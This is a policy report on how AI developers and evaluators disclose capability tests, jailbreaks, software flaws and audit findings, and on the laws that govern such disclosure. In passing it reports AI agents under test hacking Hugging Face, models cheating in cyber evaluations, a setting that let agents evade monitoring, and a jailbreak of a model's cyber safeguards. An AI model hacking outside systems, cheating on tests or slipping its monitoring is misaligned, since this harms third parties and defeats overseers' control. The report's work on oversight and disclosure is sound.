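The price of an attempt varies widely between models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models that anyone can download with those available only through their developers. A range attempt using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. With two downloadable models, it cost an estimated $46 (GLM-5.2) and $1.19 (DeepSeek V4-Pro). An attacker could buy about 70 DeepSeek attempts for the price of one with Opus, but they would all fail if DeepSeek could never get past a necessary step.

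Evaluators also have to define success. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) describes about 1,000 runs in which Anthropic's model searched the OpenBSD operating system for flaws. The run that found the most serious flaw cost under $50, but Carlini, Cheng and colleagues warn that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody knew in advance which run would succeed. The whole search cost just under $20,000 and also produced several dozen other findings, so if any finding counts as a success, each cost a few hundred dollars.

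The formula assumes that a failed attempt costs the attacker only money. That is reasonable for someone searching a copy of a program on their own computer, but on a company's live network, a failed attempt may alert the defenders. The ranges in AISI's comparison had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so a cost per success calculated from them would probably be too low for a well-defended company.

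### Applying OpenAI's reporting list

OpenAI's guidance lists six things that a report on a capability evaluation should include. AISI's comparison of downloadable and closed models covers most of them:

| What OpenAI asks for | What AISI reported |
|---|---|
| The claim | The best downloadable models trail the closed ones by 4 to 7 months |
| The content of the test | 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, and simulated networks including The Last Ones |
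| The system tested | The names of the models and some refusals by DeepSeek V4-Pro, but not the harness or reasoning settings |
| The budget | Five attempts of 2.5 million tokens per short task; ten runs of up to 100 million tokens on The Last Ones; prices |
| Elicitation | No special effort to get the best from the downloadable models, so their scores are probably slightly low |
| Checks on validity | How AISI got past the refusals, but nothing about cheating or contamination |

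The gap in the last row matters because AISI found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, and readers of the comparison alone cannot tell whether cheating affected these scores.

The right set-up depends on what the test is meant to show. Giving every model the same budget is fair when the aim is to compare them, as it was here. But the same scores would be poor evidence that GLM-5.2 cannot do something, because showing that would require testers to try as hard as a capable attacker.

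OpenAI makes its list subject to a broad exception for "any security or confidentiality concerns". Those concerns can justify withholding the configuration of a practice network that is still in use, but they hardly apply to the budget, the number of attempts or the cost per success. A hospital deciding how much to spend on security could use all three figures.

### Flaws in other people's software

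Coordinated vulnerability disclosure means privately telling a program's maintainers about a flaw and publishing the details later. A publication deadline stops a slow company from leaving its users unprotected indefinitely.

AI has strained this arrangement because models find flaws faster than people can check and fix them. By November 2, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of fixes for 629 of those flaws, about 12%. Outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of nearly 38,000 candidate flaws and confirmed 94% of the ones they reviewed. Earlier, while Anthropic staff were checking and submitting the first flaw Claude found in Firefox, Claude found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, encouraged the staff to submit all their findings in bulk without checking each one.

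Open-source projects have begun to pool this work. About 20 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, founded a shared response team called Akrites in June 2026, according to the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026).

Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about deadlines for disclosing software flaws. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* aims for publication of details 30 days after the company reports a serious flaw and 45 days after it reports any other, or when a fix comes out if that is sooner. Maintainers who are making progress can get another 14 days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the target is 7 days. These rules cover flaws reported from January 1, 2027. The deadline for flaws reported before then is 90 days.

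OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no strict deadline. OpenAI usually discloses a flaw publicly only with the maintainer's consent, but it may do so without consent if, for example, attackers are exploiting the flaw or the maintainer does not respond.

Both policies have drawbacks. Only 12% of the flaws have been fixed, and although many of Anthropic's reports are recent, a 30-day deadline could often expire before an overloaded maintainer has finished. Under OpenAI's policy, the public may never learn what the model found, and a negligent company has less pressure to act. Deadlines seem better for public understanding, as long as Anthropic keeps its promise to send reports no faster than maintainers can handle them.

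Even after a fix is available, Anthropic will generally wait 30 days before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install the fix. This wait protects people less than it used to. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could turn a published fix into a working attack without human help, so attackers may not need the details.

A developer can publish summary figures about the flaws its model finds long before it can safely describe them. In April, over 99% of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched, so Anthropic described very few of them. It still reported that professional reviewers had checked 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating on 89% of them.

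Confidentiality terms can also keep findings from people who need them. Anthropic first offered Mythos Preview to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, whose terms originally barred them from sharing findings outside the programme. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic changed the terms in May 2026 to let partners who followed responsible disclosure rules share findings with regulators, software maintainers and the public.

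### Proving a finding without revealing it

A company that claims to have found thousands of secret flaws could be exaggerating. Carlini and colleagues conceded that their claims were hard to verify, so they published cryptographic hashes of some of the documents they were withholding.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, but changing one comma gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the file, or write two different files that give the same string. A developer can use these properties to commit itself to a secret document:

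1. It writes up the flaw and calculates the hash of the file.
2. It publishes the hash and keeps the file private.
3. When disclosure is safe, it publishes the file.
4. Anyone can calculate the hash of that file and compare it with the one published earlier. If the two match, the developer has not changed the file since.

Anthropic now keeps a public ledger of 7,349 such hashes. One entry from November 1 shows only the date, a string beginning 7a7d464d009b and the label "pre-disclosure". Anthropic adds the severity ratings when it notifies the maintainer, and names the project and the type of flaw only when the disclosure period ends. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), each hashed file includes the technical details, the steps to reproduce the flaw and the severity ratings at the time, so the company cannot later make a finding look more impressive without anyone noticing.

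Carlini and colleagues point out that the hidden file behind a hash could be empty, so nobody can tell whether the flaw is real until Anthropic publishes the file. The dates in the ledger come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it calculated or listed the hash. Proving when a hash appeared would require an independent copy of the ledger from that time.

A company could also make thousands of commitments and reveal only the best findings. Anthropic guards against this by never removing a hash and by marking findings it has withdrawn. The ledger lets outsiders check whether Anthropic meets its deadlines. In June 2026 the security firm VulnCheck complained that Anthropic had not revealed ten findings by the 90-day deadline, and that 168 more would reach the deadline within a month.

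AI developers could use the same method for their own tests. For example, a developer that did not want to announce its alarm threshold before a test could publish a hash of it and reveal the number afterwards, which would show that it had not changed the threshold to suit the result. It would have to add a long random string to the threshold before hashing it. Otherwise anyone could hash every whole number from 0 to 100 and see which one matched.

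### Weaknesses in a model's safeguards

Someone who finds a jailbreak can also report it privately and publish after a fix, but it can be hard to tell when a safeguard is fixed. AISI's red-teamers took six hours to develop the attack that defeated GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. The Decoder reports that OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem stopped AISI from checking the final version. Before announcing a fix, a developer should ideally have the people who found the weakness test the repair, and it should publish whether they did.

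A complete fix may also be impossible. Anthropic says it aimed to make jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 either narrow or very expensive to produce, and to catch the rest through monitoring. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of harmful requests, in two of four leading models. If researchers had to wait until a model had no such weaknesses, they might never publish.

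Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or after a set period, depending on the case, while keeping the full prompts and harmful outputs confidential. Without a time limit, a developer could keep a weakness secret by never finishing the fix.

Developers can publish the severity of a weakness earlier, but they have had no agreed scale for it. When the US government blocked Fable 5 in June 2026, reportedly because of a narrow cyber jailbreak, Anthropic replied that it had received no worrying jailbreak of that kind that led to a harmful result. Outsiders had no common standard for judging who was right. Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. With a shared scale, a developer could report that a weakness was severe, took six hours to find and was awaiting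 a fix, without revealing the method.

Researchers who find a flaw in an AI system often have nowhere to report it. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36% offered no disclosure channel and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

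The existing reporting routes can also stop people from disclosing what they find. Both companies' CBRN programmes require a confidentiality agreement, and Anthropic's agreement covers even weaknesses the company has fixed. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 lets anyone submit a report without such an agreement, tell other affected companies and publish at a time coordinated with Anthropic.

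In its bug bounty terms on the platform HackerOne, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to disclose nothing until they have its written confirmation. It does not give other companies that much control over disclosure when it finds flaws in their software. Anthropic would be more consistent if it set a default deadline after which researchers could publish flaws in its own safeguards, with extensions when a fix is difficult.

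A jailbreak may work on several companies' models, so telling one developer is not always enough. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) introduced FLARE-AI, a system for sending one report to everyone affected. At its launch in July, only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports. Reports can go to CERT/CC, a long-established centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws. Its experts can review a report and arrange disclosure with the affected companies.

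### Legal protection for good-faith testers

Testing a model's safeguards usually means asking for things that the developer's terms of service forbid. Researchers who do this may lose their accounts or be sued, while criminals ignore the terms. In a 2024 post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow the company's disclosure rules (a legal safe harbour), and not to suspend their accounts for that research (a technical safe harbour).

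Many companies already protected people who looked for traditional security problems, such as ways into another user's account, but not people who tested for harmful outputs. The legal risk comes mainly from two American laws, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a section of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act that restricts bypassing technical protections. Longpre and colleagues note that when *The New York Times* sued OpenAI, the company alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

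One objection is that an attacker could pretend to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection would depend on what the person did, which a court can judge afterwards, so someone who sold a jailbreak to criminals would not qualify. This answer works well for lawsuits but less well for account suspensions, because the company has to decide immediately whether to block requests that look exactly like an attack.

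One proposal for protecting researchers' accounts is to have independent reviewers approve researchers in advance or hear appeals after a suspension. Advance approval seems necessary for tests involving weapons, since an automatic exemption from blocking would be very useful to a malicious applicant. A company's promise would not bind prosecutors, although its permission would make a hacking charge harder to sustain.

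OpenAI responded to an early draft of the proposal by extending its legal protection to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre, Appel et al., 2025), a paper with 34 authors, made the call for protection part of a broader plan that also includes standard reports and shared systems for delivering them.

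## Who checks what the public cannot see?

People who test a public model can report what they find, but they can't read a developer's private results or test a model before its release. Those checks require the developer to give a reviewer access, and everyone else relies on the reviewer's published conclusion, as with STREAM's attestations. Financial audits already work this way. Investors don't see a company's invoices, but an auditor can, and signs a statement about whether the accounts are fair.

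*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI needs something similar, because publishing more would not be enough. Many of the important details are rightly confidential, and it takes an expert to interpret them. Outsiders also have good reason to doubt a company that checks its own work.

Outside review is a poor replacement for publication if the reviewer sees too little or can't report what it saw.

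### Who has the last word on a report

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from the company's contracts with outside testers. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has its own standard, AEF-1, which SecureBio helped write and has adopted. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes terms for reviewers who work in a developer's offices.

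| Terms | Who approves the text | What the developer can remove | What readers learn about removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's contract extracts | OpenAI, in writing | Anything confidential, including the tester's own results from unreleased models | The extracts require no notice |
| AEF-1, as SecureBio applies it | SecureBio | Confidential business information, but not poor results | Whether the removals affect the conclusions |
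| The proposal for embedded assessments | The evaluator | Certain kinds of sensitive information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable | Whether the removals affect the conclusions |

OpenAI's power over a report depends largely on what counts as confidential. Suppose a tester asks an unreleased model 40 of its own questions, and the model gets 30 right. Under the extracts, that score is OpenAI's confidential information, even though the tester wrote the questions and graded the answers. One extract exempts noncommercial research on versions that OpenAI has made generally available, but this doesn't cover tests of a version that is never released. Another makes the terms of the agreement confidential, so testers could not have freely told readers about the approval clause before OpenAI published it.

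OpenAI says it reviews testers' reports to protect confidential information and to check facts. Both reasons are reasonable, but the extract does not limit OpenAI to them. In practice, the company has approved reports by METR, Apollo and Irregular. It offers to pay all its testers, though some decline, and payment never depends on the result.

AEF-1 addresses a problem with redacted reports, which is that readers cannot tell whether a removal is material, meaning that it would change how someone judges the conclusions. A black bar might hide a supplier's name, which is not material, or the fact that the safeguards were off for half the tests, which is. SecureBio promises to say whether its report contains any material removals. It also withholds hazardous biological details on its own initiative, so the developer is not responsible for every gap.

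In September 2026 evaluators published a letter setting out their minimum conditions for working inside AI companies. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. According to Reuters, the letter calls for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. An evaluator working under OpenAI's approval clause could not meet the condition on findings. Charnock and colleagues say evaluators should also disclose their conflicts of interest and avoid significant commercial ties to the developer.

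### The negotiations of October 2026

In September the companies seemed to concede the point publicly. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence".

Two unnamed people told Reuters that as late as October 5, both companies were privately seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, partly to protect trade secrets. By October 8, Anthropic seemed to have softened its position with some evaluators.

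Anthropic replied that evaluators control their methods, conclusions and what they publish if it has worked with them before. With new firms, it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports while the firms learn how its models work. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It removes confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

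OpenAI's reply describes a narrower power than the one in its 2025 extracts, but the definition of "confidential" still matters. Reuters saw a contract that can stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If confidential information includes the evaluator's own scores, a company can still remove the main finding after giving up its right to approve the text.

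Anthropic's rule for new firms is also a problem, because readers have no track record by which to judge a new evaluator, and a first report that needed the company's approval will do little to build one. Anthropic had chosen Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, but had not settled how Faculty would report its findings.

Even when a contract has no approval clause, the developer has some influence because it chooses which evaluators get access. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". An evaluator that hopes to be invited back may soften a report without being asked.

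### How OpenAI edited the Hugging Face report

In July 2026, AI agents being tested by OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then invited METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings and, unusually, how OpenAI influenced the text.

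OpenAI let the researchers examine only the period from June 26 to July 13. The company excluded earlier incidents during training, a later incident affecting its own systems, and its own investigation and planned fixes. The researchers expected to spend two days on site but spent six, over three visits. After they noted gaps in the data in two successive reports to OpenAI, the company gave them a more complete set of transcripts on the last visit.

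OpenAI agreed from the start that Wijk and colleagues could describe the general scope and terms of their work. OpenAI could remove any other nonpublic information from the report. It removed some figures and part of one agent's name, and limited the report to 30 word-for-word excerpts of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. The researchers paraphrased some of the other excerpts and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. They stated on the first page that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report noted it.

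The edits that readers cannot see are more troubling. After feedback from OpenAI, the researchers changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Such changes can matter even when the facts stay the same. For example, a worrying finding on page 2 will reach many more readers than the same finding on page 70.

The researchers acknowledge that they knew their report might discourage other developers from bringing in outsiders after a serious incident, and that this affected how they drafted, edited and redacted it. They still stand by their claims and conclusions. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and estimate that they used about $400,000 worth.

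The public could read how OpenAI's agents reasoned, in their own words, only because outside investigators published it. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI's 37-page account appeared on the same day as the outsiders' 91-page report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*. According to a blog post, *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, OpenAI's account quoted essentially none of the agents' reasoning. One reader, commenting on the LessWrong forum's copy of the outside report, argued that no other industry would call such a report independent. That is fair as a description of OpenAI's legal power, but it undervalues the public's access to the agents' reasoning.

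The two reports also did not check each other. The researchers did not see OpenAI's account before it was published, and confirming it was not part of their job. A reader who saw both reports on the same day could easily have assumed that they had been checked against each other.

Publishing a list of the changes made at the developer's request would have addressed much of the criticism. An entry such as "We moved this finding to an appendix" would reveal no secrets and would let readers judge whether the change was reasonable.

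### Reviewers inside the building

The Hugging Face investigation was an embedded assessment, in which evaluators get access similar to an employee's, usually in the developer's offices. They can use internal systems, question staff and read documents. METR carried out the first embedded assessment in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents.

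That evaluator found several flaws Anthropic had not known about. One bug had left some agents' activity unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours. Another allowed an agent to avoid the monitoring entirely after a change to a single setting. METR thought some flaws would have been very hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure, so even a detailed model report would probably not have revealed them.

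Charnock and colleagues describe four levels of public disclosure for this kind of work. Suppose an evaluator finds that a developer's biological filters miss 12 of 40 disguised requests in Portuguese, but only 1 of 40 in English. The public might read:

| Level | What the public would read |
|---|---|
| No information | Nothing |
| A statement that the review occurred | "We reviewed the company's biological filters from May 4 to May 15." |
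| A summary report | "The filters are much weaker in some languages than in others. We had time to test only two. The company should retrain them." |
| A detailed report | "The filters missed 12 of 40 requests in Portuguese and 1 of 40 in English", with the methods, the evidence and the questions still open |

Announcing only that a review took place could be worse than saying nothing, because people may assume that the developer passed. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least once a quarter. The developer would reply publicly, saying which recommendations it will follow and when, and why it rejects the others.

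Before publication, the developer would have a limited time to correct errors and ask for removals. It could remove information that is sensitive for security or commercial reasons, legally privileged, or confidential to another company, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. Amodei proposed similar limits. In the example, the developer could ask the evaluator to leave out the word "Portuguese" until it had fixed the filters, but it could not remove the 12 failures. The evaluator would then tell readers whether the missing word affected the conclusions.

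The weak point in this rule is the phrase "commercially sensitive". A determined lawyer could apply it, like "proprietary", to almost any unfavourable finding. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing unresolved disagreements next to the findings. Naming a neutral referee in the contract would also help.

They also consider an exit clause, which would let a developer block publication of the findings as long as the purpose and dates of the review became public. Suppose evaluators review 50 of 100 new models and find serious problems in 10, and the developers block all 10 reports. Without these announcements, the public sees 40 reports and can't tell which of the other 60 models have known problems. With them, the public can also see that 10 of those 60 had a review but no report. A developer might have an innocent reason for blocking a report, but people would know to ask what it was.

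An exit clause might persuade a reluctant company to take part. Charnock and colleagues would still prefer a guarantee that developers cannot block findings, and a company that has already promised evaluators editorial independence has little excuse not to give one.

Even when an evaluator controls the text of its report, readers may not learn about every omission. For its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, METR received private information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and none of them had the right to approve the text. METR still removed some context without marking each place it did so. A contract therefore needs to cover both who controls the text and how the report will mark omissions.

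### How much confidence a review deserves

A surveyor who has lifted the floorboards can say more about a house than one who has seen only photographs. Brundage and colleagues want audits of AI companies to carry a label that makes this kind of difference clear. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can speak mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for all developers of highly capable models.
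- **AAL-2** gives the auditor more private information, so that it depends less on the company's word and can assess risks across the whole company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- **AAL-3 and AAL-4** are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out the possibility that the company had deceived it about anything significant.

An auditor working at today's levels cannot rule out such deception, and a reader who sees only the words "independently audited" would not know that. Publishing the audit's level and the evaluator's access would reveal no secrets. Charnock and colleagues proposed a separate three-level scale for access in their January paper. At the lowest level, an evaluator can only put questions to the model and gets little information about it. At the highest, the evaluator can inspect and retrain the model and gets comprehensive information.

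Brundage and colleagues also want audit conclusions to expire, because a developer may change a model or its safeguards within weeks, and the audit would no longer describe the current system. They suggest giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators, and publishing a summary or a redacted version.

Money can also bias an auditor. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help set up. A pooled fund would make each auditor less financially dependent on a single client. But the industry would still be paying, so the fund would need managers the companies cannot dismiss.

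Independent auditors can't make up for weak tests. Researchers told NPR that evaluations often fail to predict how a system will behave in the real world (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Auditors should report that limit along with their results.

### Testing a model without seeing it

Evaluators also have secrets, such as their test questions, which a developer may see if it runs an outside test on its own servers. If the developer sends the model to the evaluator instead, somebody could steal the weights.

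Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, describe this conflict with sets. Let P be the information that one side wants to keep private and R the information that it needs from the other. With M for the model's owner and E for the evaluator, the two sides have a mutual privacy problem when:

P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

The evaluator and the developer each need something that the other wants to withhold. For example, the evaluator may need a version of the model without safeguards, which the developer does not want to hand over. The developer may want to read the test questions to check that nobody is misusing that version, but the evaluator needs to keep them secret.

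In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a way around part of this problem. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, call the method double-blind because Google could not see the questions and the evaluators could not see the model's weights. The evaluators were Singapore's AI Safety Institute and AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing. They tested a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The test used a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that protects what is inside even from the machine's operator, and it worked roughly like this:

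1. Both sides approved the code that would run in the enclave, and the hardware let them confirm that it was the code they had approved.
2. Google supplied the model's weights and the evaluator supplied its questions, both encrypted.
3. The model answered the questions inside the enclave.
4. The evaluator alone decrypted the answers and graded them.

Evaluators had previously relied on promises and contracts to stop a developer from keeping their questions. With the enclave, they did not have to.

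The enclave protected both sides' secrets, but the public learned very little about the model. According to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score for Gemini. The enclave did not require withholding the score, which was the only part of the test that everyone could have seen without learning either side's secrets.

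The method is also still new. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a 2024 trial in which Anthropic and the UK's AISI used only public material, including the old model GPT-2. Charnock and colleagues noted in January that enclaves still needed everyone involved to be online at the same time, and that such tools had to become more efficient before evaluators could rely on them at scale. An enclave can't replace interviews with staff or show whether a developer ignored a warning.

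### When the government is the only reader

Governments can read what a developer will not publish, and some can act on it. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators send the most serious unresolved findings to a government body in a largely unredacted report. This would help most if the public knew what the government was checking for.

In August 2026, Semafor reported that the White House had discussed its framework for testing the cyber risks of new models with OpenAI and Anthropic, but did not plan to publish the details. A Semafor columnist accepted that secret tests for medicines or cars would not inspire confidence, but defended secrecy in this case. The columnist argued that early access gives the government a head start on learning what new models can do, which could be valuable for both attack and defence and which it would want to keep private anyway. The columnist also argued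 that the science is too young for anyone to certify a model as safe, so there is not yet much of a framework to keep secret.

On September 9, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups asked President Trump to publish the framework. The signatories ranged from the progressive Center for American Progress to the free-market Americans for Prosperity. They argued that the government had gained the power to deny or restrict the public's access to a model, and that people could not hold the government to account for using that power under secret rules. They also warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source developers, and said Congress needed to see it before writing a law. They accepted that some parts might have to stay secret.

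The columnist's first argument is a good reason to withhold test questions, practice networks and findings about what a particular model can break into. It doesn't justify hiding which models the framework covers, who reviews the results, or what happens when a model does badly. The Federal Reserve made a similar distinction when it withheld parts of its stress-test models but published the results.

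The second argument is a better reason to publish the framework than to withhold it. If the framework contains little, releasing it would reveal little, and Congress would learn that the government's testing is less substantial than it sounds. Publishing an early version might make officials slower to change it, as Barr feared for the bank tests, but they could label it a draft and revise it on a fixed schedule.

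The harm to smaller developers may be limited for now, because the vetting would cover only top-tier American models, according to a Politico report cited by Semafor. But a company about to reach that tier cannot prepare for a standard it has not read.

If the White House still refuses, members of Congress or an inspector general could read the framework in confidence and report publicly on whether a model could fail it.

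## What do laws and public commitments require developers to publish?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that set a minimum for what the largest AI developers must publish, and the European Union has a code of practice that covers similar topics. California's law and the EU code already apply. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. It concerns "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological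 or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 copy most of this. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the three laws as sharing one template. The table compares them with the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The Illinois details come from the engrossed bill, a version printed before final passage.

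| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2027; audits from 2028 | Since August 2025; fines since August 2026 |
| **Public** | Safety framework; for each new model, summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | The same, with the framework "in detail" | The same as California, plus a yearly audit report | Summaries of the framework and model report, where needed to assess or reduce the risk |
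| **Authority only** | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months; critical incidents within 15 days | The same, but incidents within 72 hours | The same, but incidents within 72 hours | The full framework and model report; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days |
| **May be redacted** | Trade secrets and material sensitive for security, public safety or legal reasons | The same | The same | From the public summaries: sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken safeguards |
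| **Highest penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Signing the EU code is voluntary, and Meta refused. The fines come from the EU's AI Act, which binds developers whether they sign or not. The code is one way to show that they comply with the Act.

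For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, California's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, while the European maximum is $600 million. New York's law would originally have allowed penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. In March 2026, the governor signed an amendment that cut those figures, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley.

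### Summaries instead of methods

None of the three state laws requires a developer to publish its test methods for a particular model. When a large developer releases a model, SB 53 requires summaries of the assessments it carried out under its own framework, of their results, of how far outside evaluators were involved, and of any other steps it took to follow the framework. The following invented statement might be enough:

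> We assessed the model for biological, chemical and cyber risks under our safety framework. It did not reach our thresholds for catastrophic risk. An outside firm ran some of the biological tests. Our safety committee reviewed the results before release.

This statement omits how many questions the testers asked, whether the safeguards were on, what the model scored and what score would have caused alarm. Nothing in the law's text clearly forbids publishing only this, but a developer who did so would be taking some risk, because no court has ruled on how short a summary can be.

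An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required developers to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail" and to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030. Legislators removed both requirements before the bill passed, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the loss of testing disclosure among the changes that made the law narrower than SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024.

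Under SB 53, a system card counts as the required report if it contains the right information (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025), so developers that already published system cards had little to change. The law makes more difference to companies that would otherwise publish nothing. A large developer that released a model above the computing threshold today and withheld all its biological and cyber results, as Meta did with Llama 4, would be breaking the law.

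The definition of catastrophic risk leaves out some tests that the public might care about. Developers must summarize studies of how much a model helps someone build a biological weapon, but they may not have to summarize studies of how much it helps a human hacker, because a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. The law does not cover everyday harms, such as bad answers to people in a mental health crisis.

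Developers also do not have to report publicly on models they use only internally. A developer must publish a report when it makes a model available for a third party to use, even if only a few approved organisations get access. For internal use, it sends California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk. The state's public records law does not apply to these summaries, so journalists cannot use it to obtain them.

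New York's law may require somewhat more about methods than California's. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it defines and assesses its capability thresholds, while California's law requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" them. A New York official could reasonably argue that a framework that lacks a usable threshold, as Anthropic's does for CB-2, is not detailed enough. But "in detail" applies only to the framework, and New York accepts summaries of the tests on each new model, as California does.

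The EU code requires developers to disclose much more about their test methods, but mostly to the regulator. Davis Wright Tremaine contrasts California's public reports with the EU's reports to regulators, which is accurate for test methods. A developer who signs the code gives the EU's AI Office a model report that explains its risk assessments and includes at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. A developer choosing its own examples could pick the reassuring ones. The public version needs only high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards.

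Charnock and colleagues note that the code also requires qualified, independent outsiders to evaluate the model. Exceptions apply, for instance, if the developer searched early for suitable evaluators and found none. California only requires a developer to disclose the extent to which it used outside evaluators, so a developer that used none could comply by saying so.

### California's redaction clause

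SB 53 lets a developer remove information from a document it publishes under the law, but only if the removal is necessary for one of five purposes:

- protecting the developer's trade secrets
- protecting the developer's cybersecurity
- protecting public safety
- protecting US national security
- complying with a federal or state law

The list does not include embarrassment or confidential business information in general. Confidential business information is a broader category than trade secrets, and many evaluators' contracts protect it.

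A developer that redacts something must also describe "the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version, as far as it can without revealing what it is trying to protect. It must keep the unredacted information for five years. New York and Illinois use almost identical wording.

Suppose a developer removes two sentences about an attack on its biological filters. It could print "Two sentences removed: wording that defeats a safeguard we have not yet fixed. Reason: public safety." Readers would learn that the weakness exists and that the developer had a good reason to withhold the wording. A label reading only "Removed for public safety" gives the reason but hardly describes what kind of material is missing. The law lets the developer say less if the description could help an attacker.

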